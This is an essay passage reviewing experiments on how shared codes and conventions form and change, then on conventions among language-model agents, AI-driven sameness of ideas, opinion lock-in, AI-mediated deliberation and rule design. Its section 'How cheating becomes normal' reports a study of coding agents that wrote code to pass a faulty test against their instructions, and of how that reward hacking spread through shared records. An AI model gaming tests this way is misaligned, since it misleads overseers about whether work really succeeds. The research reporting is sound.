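Shared codes should be hard to leave or change if they are cages, but adjustable if they are exoskeletons. Enfield thinks a culture is easier to get into than out of, and Arrow's point that people can't recover the effort of learning a code helps explain why. Neither Enfield nor Arrow measured the difficulty, but experimenters have measured it on a small scale by getting people to invent codes and then trying to overturn or merge them.

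### How pairs settle on one name

Many of these experiments build on the naming game, which grew out of Luc Steels's work on software agents in the 1990s. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes the standard version. Each player starts with an empty list of names for the same object. At each turn, a speaker and a hearer are chosen at random. The speaker says a random name from their list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, both players delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it.

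The table follows four players through a short game.

| Turn | Ann's list | Ben's list | Cal's list | Dee's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann invents "Mary" and says it to Ben | Mary | Mary | – | – |
| 2. Cal invents "Lucy" and says it to Dee | Mary | Mary | Lucy | Lucy |
| 3. Ben says "Mary" to Cal | Mary | Mary | Lucy, Mary | Lucy |
| 4. Cal says "Mary" to Ann | Mary | Mary | Mary | Lucy |
| 5. Cal says "Mary" to Dee | Mary | Mary | Mary | Lucy, Mary |
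| 6. Ann says "Mary" to Dee | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |

No player was trying to get the whole group to agree. At turn 4 Cal could just as easily have said "Lucy", and that name might then have won. Early accidents matter as they do in Pólya's urn, but players delete losing names, so a group that mixes freely ends up with only one. After that nobody has another name to say, so the convention lasts until someone introduces a new name.

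Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a similar game with people recruited online. Two players at a time saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Players saw what their partner had typed but didn't know how many people were in the group. When any two players could be paired, one name had spread to more than 60 percent of a group of 24 by round 12, and to everybody by round 22. A group of 96 took about as long.

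Other groups never agreed on a single name, because each player met only the same four neighbours. In some of these groups, half the pairs were matching by round 4, but after 25 rounds several names were still in use, and the most popular was used by a third of the players on average. A player whose four neighbours all say "Mary" has no reason to switch to "Lucy", even if most of the group says it. How hard a code is to change therefore depends partly on whom its users meet.

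Names are also an easy case, since people don't much mind which one is adopted. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* describes a computer model of political opinions in which people who influenced one another only locally did not converge on a shared opinion unless an institution also influenced them.

### Why large groups choose similar categories

If names catch on by accident, separate groups should end up with different ones. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) tested this in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, with 1,480 people and a series of 1,500 ambiguous shapes, each blending into the next. A speaker saw three shapes and typed a label of up to six characters for one of them, and a hearer had to pick the shape it referred to. Because no shape appeared twice, players could reuse a label only by treating different shapes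 as the same kind of thing.

Pairs who played alone developed very different vocabularies. On average, only 6 percent of the labels used by either of two pairs were used by both. For two groups of 50, the figure was 50 percent. Players in larger groups saw more labels, but the vocabularies of those groups ended up more alike.

Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by arguing that a label spreads once enough people have proposed it independently. Suppose the threshold is a quarter of the group. If 35 percent of people would call a certain shape a "crab", that label reaches the threshold in about 68 percent of groups of 6 and 93 percent of groups of 50. A label that only 10 percent would think of reaches it in about 11 percent of groups of 6 but only 0.1 percent of groups of 50. Unusual labels are therefore more likely to spread by chance in small groups than in large ones.

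Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether "crab" had won because it suited the shapes best. They ran six more groups of 24 in which 37 percent of the players worked for the experimenters and used the rare label "sumo" for the shapes that others tended to call crabs. "Sumo" won in all six groups, so early popularity can evidently outweigh a better fit.

These results make the codes of large societies look less arbitrary than Enfield's urn suggests, because large groups favour categories that many people would have chosen anyway. But a person who sees the shapes in an unusual way has some chance of getting a partner to adopt their categories, and almost no chance of getting a group of 50 to do so. All the players lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, so they started with the same vocabulary. Groups with different languages might not have converged so closely.

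### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked what it takes to change a name once everybody uses it, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. Ten groups of 20 to 30 people each settled on a name for a face, and participants could win or lose ten cents in each round. Confederates in each group then began to use a different name and kept to it.

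In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, the old name stayed in use, and on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, between 72 and 100 percent of the other players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed to change the name was 21 percent of its group. In one comparison, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

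A driver gains by switching sides only once most other drivers have switched. Players can switch sooner because they don't know what the whole group is doing. Centola and colleagues model them as remembering about the last 12 names they heard and using the most common one. If 15 percent of a group says the new name, a player will hear it in at least 7 of 12 meetings only about once in 1,500 times. At 25 percent, this happens about once in 70 times. Each player who switches starts saying the new name too, which makes the next player more likely to switch, so the change speeds up.

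Centola and colleagues think the minority needed to change a convention can be larger or smaller than 25 percent. In their model, players who remember a hundred past meetings switch to a new name only when the minority promoting it reaches about 40 percent. If players think the new name is twice as good as the old one, less than 10 percent is enough.

The confederates were following instructions, whereas real dissenters would lose money by persisting. When a quarter of the group uses the new name, a dissenter matches about one partner in four and loses an average of five cents a round, while a player who keeps to the old name gains five. The experiment shows what a committed quarter of a group can do, but it doesn't explain how that many people would become committed.

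### Merging two private languages

A person who leaves one code usually has to learn another, and a company merger forces many people to do this at once. The economists Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer simulated a small merger in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003). They gave pairs of students the same 16 pictures of office scenes. In each round one student, the "manager", had to get the other, the "employee", to pick out eight of them in the right order. The students swapped roles every round and earned more the faster they finished.

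At first the descriptions were long. One pair described a picture by its two men and one woman, their clothes and hair, and the charts on their computers. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture "Uday Rao" because a man in it looked like a professor who was teaching them both.

After 20 rounds the experimenters merged two pairs. For ten more rounds, the manager from one pair described the pictures to their old partner and the other pair's employee at the same time. The other pair's manager took no further part. The table gives average completion times across the 11 mergers.

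| Stage | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 |
| Tenth round | 95 |
| Last round before the merger | 48 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| Rounds 1–5 after the merger | 111 |
| Rounds 6–10 after the merger | 61 |

The merger undid about two-fifths of the time saved since the first round. It slowed both employees, since the old partner had to wait through explanations meant for the newcomer. Over the last five rounds before the merger, the average time was 52 seconds. In the first round after it, the newcomer took 146 seconds and the old partner 114. By the fourth, both took about 80, but the merged groups never got back to 52. Five groups that had three members from the start learned as fast as the pairs, so group size doesn't explain the slowdown.

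Whether the merger was worthwhile depends on labour costs. Three people now did the work of four, so a firm paying fixed wages would break even if a round took 69 seconds. The merged groups were faster than that from the sixth round on, so the merger was starting to save money even though it had looked like a failure after five rounds.

Before the merger, the students saw both pairs' completion times and predicted the merged group's average. The typical forecast was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of 43 forecasts were too low. The students knew the task well but had not allowed enough for the other pair's different names.

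Some of them then blamed each other. One manager kept describing a picture by its coffee mugs to a newcomer who knew it by the cupboard at the back. When she asked about the cupboard, the manager snapped, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" On a nine-point scale of competence, newcomers had rated their old partners at 6.7 on average but rated their new managers at 4.8. The managers' old partners rated the newcomers at 6.2 and the managers at 7.3, even though they recognised that the newcomers had the harder task.

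The evidence that people blame each other is weaker than the evidence on speed. Only seven of the 11 newcomers rated the new manager lower than their old partner, and managers' preference for their old partner over the newcomer could easily be chance. But if people tend to mistake a clash of codes for incompetence, the clash will be harder to repair. Employees might resign, or managers might dismiss them, just before the common language starts to work. Weber and Camerer suspected this would happen, but their experiment didn't let students resign or dismiss anyone.

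In their 2003 draft *Organizational codes in the lab*, Camerer and Weber report that groups with strong, settled codes did worse when they faced new situations. This fits Arrow's view that firms must trade flexibility against efficiency, and gives some support to Wilson's hope for cultures that practise revising themselves. Camerer and Weber also compared groups in which one founder made up all the names with groups whose members took turns. The groups with a founder earned more, but their members were less satisfied and contributed less to a common fund afterwards.

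People can also keep a code when they no longer need it. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs try to choose the same one of two colours. Pairs did this by ranking the colours, and kept using their ranking even after they could see each other's screens, which may have offered a simpler method. Experienced players paired with someone new to the game reached a convention faster than before, but it was a different one. They had kept the skill of making a code but not the code itself, which is more hopeful for people who leave than Arrow's account would suggest.

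### Who volunteers to join

Weber and Camerer assigned people to merged groups, whereas people often choose whether to change firms or countries. In *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, Feiler and Camerer (2010) asked people who had already built a code for pictures to bid the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group. The two lowest bidders joined. On average, people judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but those who joined had been too optimistic, which Feiler and Camerer call an "organizational winner's curse".

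Suppose joining would cost anyone $5 in lost earnings, and five people estimate the cost at $3, $4, $5, $6 and $7. Their average estimate is correct. If each asks to be paid their own estimate and only the two who ask for the least join, those two receive $3 and $4 and end up $2 and $1 worse off. So the disappointment of people who move is poor evidence that everybody underestimates the difficulty.

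By the same arithmetic, those who stay may be making the opposite mistake. The people who guessed $6 and $7 would have refused an offer of $5.50, even though accepting it would have left them better off. Their mistake is harder to see because they never find out what joining would have been like. If leaving a language or profession works similarly, some people who feel caged are overestimating how hard it would be to leave.

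### Conventions among AI agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game with language models as the players. In most of their tests, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and chose a letter from a list of ten. Each copy had a record of its last five meetings, and the instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models, all the copies were using the same letter by about round 15.

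Some letters won far more often than others, even where single agents had no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 picked each about half the time in its first move, but all 40 groups ended on M. The cause was how the model reacted to failure. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time.

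The researchers then added agents that never gave up the losing letter. The table shows how many of these agents it took to overturn an established convention when the convention was M, the letter that groups of that model tended to choose, and when it was Q.

| Model | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | none | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
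| Llama 2 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

All four models are more than two years old, so these numbers are weak evidence about current ones. But they range from zero to two-thirds, so someone who used the 25 percent from the human experiment to predict when a system of AI agents will change its habits could be badly wrong.

Larger groups of agents are more predictable but don't necessarily settle on what a single agent would choose. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of several sizes using the choices that four models made in each situation. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same slight preferences between "her" and "his", but groups based on two of the models tended to settle on "her" and the other groups on "his". Beyond a certain size, which varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, a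 group that agreed at all always agreed on the same word. Size could therefore favour a word that few agents would have picked alone, whereas in the human grouping game it favoured labels that many people had thought of independently.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) extends the point from words to opinions. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence was as strong in larger groups as in smaller ones, or slightly stronger.

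### How cheating becomes normal

Agents can pick up practices that break their instructions, not just harmless conventions about letters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

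Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The cheating that spread was closer to a norm than to a convention like driving on the right, because an agent that cheats passes the test whatever the others do. The written rule stayed the same, but the agents followed what the record showed the system would accept.

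Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. When the record said that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Agents can no longer take a rejected cheat as permission, but they can still learn from it how to pass the test.

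The timing of the warning mattered more. When an honest teammate warned about a cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came after an acceptance. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels, about 30 percent of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure, compared with 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

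Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost vanished. The habit depended mostly on what the agents could see, so replacing them and clearing the record may undo it in a way that has no equivalent for people. It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

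### From ten-cent games to livelihoods

The people in these experiments had a few dollars at stake and had usually learned the code less than an hour earlier. Higher stakes might make conventions firmer. In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016), pairs who could react to each other continuously settled into more stable patterns when more money depended on the outcome.

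Higher stakes probably matter most for the people who try to start a change. In Centola and colleagues' model, if every payment were multiplied by a thousand, ordinary players would still use the name they heard most often, but each dissenter would lose about $50 a round instead of five cents. Where people could lose customers or a job over a mismatch, a committed quarter of the group may still be enough to change a code, but it may be almost impossible to recruit that many.

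Languages are easier to leave than the names in the game because people can use more than one, but they are also much larger. The merged groups needed about ten rounds to adjust to new names for 16 pictures, and we can't estimate from that how long people would take to adjust to a whole language.

Laws mostly don't tip in this way. If a quarter of drivers began keeping to the other side of the road, they would cause crashes long before they persuaded other drivers to switch. But a government can move everyone at once. After years of preparation, Sweden switched all its traffic from the left to the right one morning in September 1967. When no one can safely abandon a convention alone, people's freedom to change it depends on their influence over whoever can coordinate the switch.

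Professions can also require permission to take part, which none of these games does. A nurse who moves abroad may speak the new country's language and know the medicine but still be unable to work until a regulator recognises her training. In Weber and Camerer's merger, the newcomer was as quick as the old partner by the fourth round, but a nurse who learned the new code just as fast could still be shut out.

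## Does AI widen or narrow the range of thought?

Heylighen hopes that AI will let people think more playfully, while others fear that it will make them think alike. Both could be right, because AI could give each person more ideas while reducing the number of different ideas across the group.

Suppose ten villagers are planning a festival. Each has two ideas that no one else has, so the group has 20. Then they all ask a chatbot, which gives each of them five more.

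| | Ideas per person | Different ideas in the group |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2 | 20 |
| Everyone gets the same five and drops their own | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone gets the same five and keeps their own | 7 | 25 |
| Everyone gets a different five and drops their own | 5 | 50 |

Every villager gains in all three cases with a chatbot. The group loses only in the case where the chatbot gives everyone much the same ideas and people use them in place of their own.

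### How alike the models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested the first condition in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot logs. More than 70 language models from 2024 and early 2025 each answered every request 50 times. To compare answers, the researchers used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Near-copies get a similarity score close to 1, and unrelated texts get a score close to 0.

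In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. Villagers who used different chatbots might therefore still get similar ideas.

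Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the score for answers to different requests, about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic, and often a length and a tone, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. By comparison, 61 percent of all Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with 0.11 suggests.

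Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might do it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that most of them came from chatbots.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that sets of AI ideas were less varied than sets of human ideas in all 32 of its comparisons. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4. These results concern old models.

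In a more recent study, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. They then told three models each writer's age, education, first language and other details, and had the models write as that person. Every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human set. The most varied simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about three-quarters of the variety of the metaphors by people working without AI.

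### Asking for more variety

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the problem persisted in newer models. The 15 models they tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average similarity within a model was still about 0.8. Four-fifths of the metaphors about time mentioned a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics.

Rewording the request helped somewhat. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea for a topic fell from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 35 percent. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and many more answers were too obscure to classify. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise reports that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, while the models' ideas as a whole remained similar to one another.

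When Dong and Yakura increased the randomness with which models choose words, variety rose and then levelled off below the human range. Only GPT-4o mini went beyond that level, at its highest randomness setting, where one word in seven was gibberish.

### When people borrow ideas

The second condition is that people drop their own ideas. Dong and Yakura tested this by dividing their writers into three groups. One worked without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and could use, change or ignore them. The third wrote their own metaphors first, then saw AI suggestions for explaining them.

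The table shows how close the metaphors were, on average, to the centre of their set, so a higher number means less variety. Dong and Yakura used a different measure from Jiang and colleagues, so their scores aren't comparable.

| | Native English speakers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

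Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied them, but hardly changed when it only helped writers explain them. With that help, the writers kept their own ideas but explained them in a more similar style.

Readers who didn't know which metaphors involved AI rated those from the second group three to four points higher out of 100 for fit and explanation. Native speakers' metaphors also gained nearly five points for novelty and surprise. The weakest metaphors improved most in novelty, while the best improved less or not at all. Writers who want good ratings will therefore tend to accept AI suggestions, even though these make the whole collection more uniform.

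When working alone, people writing in a second language produced more varied metaphors than people writing in their first. With AI suggestions, this advantage was too small to detect, though the change could be due to chance. Some of the second-language writers chose to work with the AI in their first language and then translate, and their metaphors were the most varied of any written with AI. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the earlier point that a person who knows several codes can bring a group something its common language lacks.

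The experiment let each writer submit only one metaphor per topic, so anyone who used a suggestion had to leave out their own idea. The results can't show whether they forgot that idea or would have used it elsewhere. In a real group, people can often put forward both the suggestion and their own idea.

Groups need good ideas as well as varied ones. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 agents settled on good solutions faster than groups of only people or only AI. Groups that mixed two models also gained, but did less well than the groups with people in them.

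### Scientists and their topics

Science offers a larger test, because papers record what researchers chose to study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But a sample of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than a sample of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite each other, as if researchers were working on the same problem in parallel.

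Hao and colleagues think the focus is narrower because AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists who use them concentrate on topics where data are plentiful. Most of the AI papers in the study used older kinds of machine learning, not language models. The study also can't establish that AI caused the difference.

The study also doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so even if they cluster together, the other papers can still cover as much ground as before. The overall range of topics shrinks only if AI draws people away from topics that nobody else then takes up.

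Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured the overall variety of topics in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 by how much pairs of papers overlapped. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began years before ChatGPT. In biology and medicine it seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

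Wording changed more clearly than the choice of subject, which mostly stayed the same, as with Dong and Yakura's writers. Of about 14,500 common English words, 796 became noticeably more frequent after 2022, including "underscore". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell. However, the method may miss some narrowing of subjects. Two papers picked at random have almost nothing in common anyway, so specialists could concentrate on fewer problems without changing the average similarity much.

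In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) even found signs of widening. They followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biology and medicine. The average number of fields each scientist published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16 percent above the earlier trend. Papers also spread more evenly over topics, so the group's range grew as well as the individual's. Scientists whose prose looked most AI-assisted explored more than others, but they had already done so before 2023. The gap then widened, which could mean that AI helped them or that adventurous scientists made more use of the period's opportunities.

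People probably still chose most of the questions in all these papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, examined what happens when AI chooses them. They gave AI agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers in the same areas. The gap was 11 percent with GPT-5.4, the newest model tested. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields without a gap.

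The agents also stayed closer to the five papers than later human work did. This comparison is somewhat biased against the agents, because later human work included any paper that cited one of the five, even in passing. One system, in which several AI agents discussed each proposal, moved almost as far from its starting papers as people did. But its ideas were more alike than those of any other system, so a system can move away from earlier work without exploring many directions.

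### Opinions that come back as evidence

The studies so far treat AI as a source of ideas for people, but developers also train models on what people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when opinions keep circulating between people and models. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge. The people who hold it gain nothing from matching others, unlike drivers who keep to the usual side of the road.

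In one mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same quantity. Each gathers evidence and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence. But the report already includes the user's own opinion, so the user counts it twice, becomes more confident, and tells the AI, which then combines everyone's beliefs again.

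Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as reliable as one's own. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies an old opinion's influence by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this product is 0.9, an early mistake has about an eighth of its original influence after 20 trips, and new evidence corrects it. If the product is 1.1, the mistake has nearly seven times its original influence after 20 trips. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so it can't offset this growth, and the group becomes certain of something false.

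Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because with 100 users, weights above 0.1 are enough to meet it. Whether it is weak depends on how confidently the AI reports the opinions it has pooled. If it reports no more certainty than one typical user would, then *n* × *a* is 1, and lock-in requires *b* to be above 1, which means users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The danger therefore comes from an AI that presents many people's repeated opinions as separate pieces of evidence. The model also leaves out anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

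The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents debated questions such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations, and after each round they consulted an "authority" that had read all their views. On all four questions, the agents ended up close to one extreme. But copies of one model also converge in naming games that have no authority, so the simulation is weak evidence of how people would behave.

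Evidence from people is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, these ideas became less varied among people using GPT-4 but more varied among people using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the most active users, tracked individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred, and call the evidence preliminary. What people type to a chatbot also depends on what they think it is good for, so their requests could become more alike while their opinions stay the same.

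### Using AI to reach agreement

Sometimes a group wants to narrow its range of thought because it has to make a joint decision. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a system built for this, the Habermas Machine, which they and others at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate.

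A few people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winners. People then rank these themselves and criticise the top one. The system uses their criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes.

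The votes are combined by comparing statements two at a time. Suppose five people would rank three statements like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Lower it now | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| One person | Try it in local elections | Lower it now | Keep it at 18 |
| Two people | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower it now |

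The local trial beats each of the other options by three votes to two, although only one person likes it best. If that person instead preferred lowering the age now, that option would beat both others three to two, and the two opponents would get their last choice. This kind of vote finds a compromise only if somebody holds a position between the two sides. Otherwise, a minority has to rely on how the model drafts the statements and on the round of criticism.

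Tessler and colleagues report that the AI's first statements in the experiment reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The AI took seconds to write a statement, while the mediators took minutes.

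Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of people in Britain, who met online in the spring of 2023. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that groups of four or five discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On some topics, separate groups moved in the same direction, perhaps because they all found the same arguments convincing, or because the machine had a slight leaning that it passed on to every group.

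A later trial, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), bears on that worry. An AI helped people think through their views before they discussed them in a group. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 on the survey's scale, compared with 0.37 in the control groups, so talking accounted for much of the convergence. Opinions moved in the same overall direction with and without the AI, which suggests that it didn't steer people. But this AI prepared people for a conversation, whereas the Habermas Machine writes the text they vote on.

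Critics object to the goal of consensus as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think debate should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may work against people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers' choices about what to maximise and how to combine opinions already reflect a view of what debate is for. These objections are fair if the agreed statement replaces the discussion, but have less force if people can still see who disagreed and why. Some existing tools aim to show this, including Pol.is, which maps disagreements by grouping participants according to how they vote on one another's comments.

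The range of views can also shrink before a discussion begins. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in a debate run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A group without the sceptics starts with fewer views to reconcile. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that the need to read, write and come back is also an obstacle, however fast the mediator works. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people. Dong and Yakura's simulated writers were less varied than the people they stood for, which is a reason for caution. A representative that has a person's actual opinions might do better than one that has only their age and education.

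### The age of the models and the length of the studies

Much of this evidence concerns models that few people still use. The Habermas Machine experiments date from 2023, Qiu and colleagues studied conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dong and Yakura's writers took suggestions from GPT-4o. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are the closest to current practice, though their makers have since released stronger models. These four models showed no less sameness than the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear by itself.

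Studies have found that AI gives uniform answers and that some writers adopt them, which supports the fear that AI will make people think alike. They haven't yet shown that people's own range of ideas has shrunk, because they mostly measured texts, and the records of science since 2022 show little narrowing. Some scientists now work in more fields, which fits Heylighen's view, but there is no evidence that AI caused the change. None of these studies tested his more specific hope that people will think more freely when they no longer have to manage formal rules. To test either view, researchers would need to have the same people come up with ideas unaided, both before they start using AI and a year or more later.

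## How rules and AI systems can be designed to enable

Kohn and Schooler's results suggest that rules that leave people little to decide narrow their thinking. The people who write rules can change how much to leave open. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), the management researchers Adler and Borys argued that this kind of design determines whether employees find written procedures a help or a burden.

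Adler and Borys started from studies that seemed to contradict each other. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more formalization (written rules and procedures) went with more stress and less satisfaction. Among forest rangers it went with more satisfaction, and among industrial salespeople with more commitment. Adler and Borys thought researchers had measured how many rules people had but neglected what kind they were. In their terms, rules are enabling if they help employees master their tasks, and coercive if managers use them to force effort out of people they don't trust.

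### Lessons from a photocopier

Adler and Borys took their criteria from the design of machines. In the 1970s Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that users often walked away from a paper jam. The company had long wanted a copier that needed no intelligence from its user. When that proved unrealistic, it redesigned the machine to help people understand it. Xerox put the parts that users might need to reach at the front and those for technicians further back, and used colours to mark the difference, so that users could clear a jam themselves.

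Adler and Borys call this feature repair. Many machine shops instead locked the control panel so that operators couldn't meddle with the program. Operators had to call a technician whenever the machine stopped, and they came to welcome breakdowns and sometimes caused them. A procedure can also allow repair. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own work and wrote detailed instructions for it. If somebody departed from the instructions, the plant concluded that either the worker needed training or the instructions needed changing.

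Internal transparency means users can see how a system works and why. A machine without it shows its condition only when it fails, and in terms only technicians understand. At one company Adler and Borys studied, engineers wrote quality procedures without giving reasons and had workers sign them like contracts. The workers secretly found ways around them. Adler and Borys contrast this with another company's product development manual, which included the best example so far of each document it required. Design teams competed to get their documents into the next edition.

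Users also need to know how their task fits into the whole, which Adler and Borys call global transparency. In some computer-controlled factories, only supervisors in a control room could see the state of the whole line, while in others an operator could call up production figures for any station. Under some suggestion schemes, employees never learn who judged their idea or why it failed, whereas NUMMI explained its criteria and let workers follow a suggestion's progress.

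Flexibility means that the system advises and the user decides. Pilots, for example, can switch off an aircraft's autopilot. One company found that its engineers were secretly skipping steps in its procedure for changing product designs when they were short of time, and that some of those steps were unnecessary in some cases. It wrote a new procedure with four routes and guidance on choosing between them, so the engineers could take the short cuts openly.

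Organisations have tried all four features, but these cases don't isolate their effects. A worker who had been at the same site under General Motors said that at NUMMI "rank doesn't mean a damn thing". But the managers and the production system had changed as well as the instructions, and Adler and Borys list job security, skills and a say for employees among the conditions that make enabling rules work. A survey of police officers and support staff gives some independent support. The amount of formalization was only weakly related to emotional exhaustion, while managers' flexibility in interpreting procedures strongly predicted it among officers.

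### Whose interests a rule serves

Gouldner's factory study had already divided bureaucracy into three types. In representative bureaucracy, rules serve both managers and workers, as safety rules do. In punishment-centred bureaucracy, one side uses a rule, such as a ban on taking company property home, to justify punishing the other. In mock bureaucracy, both sides ignore the rule, as they did with no-smoking rules in the 1950s.

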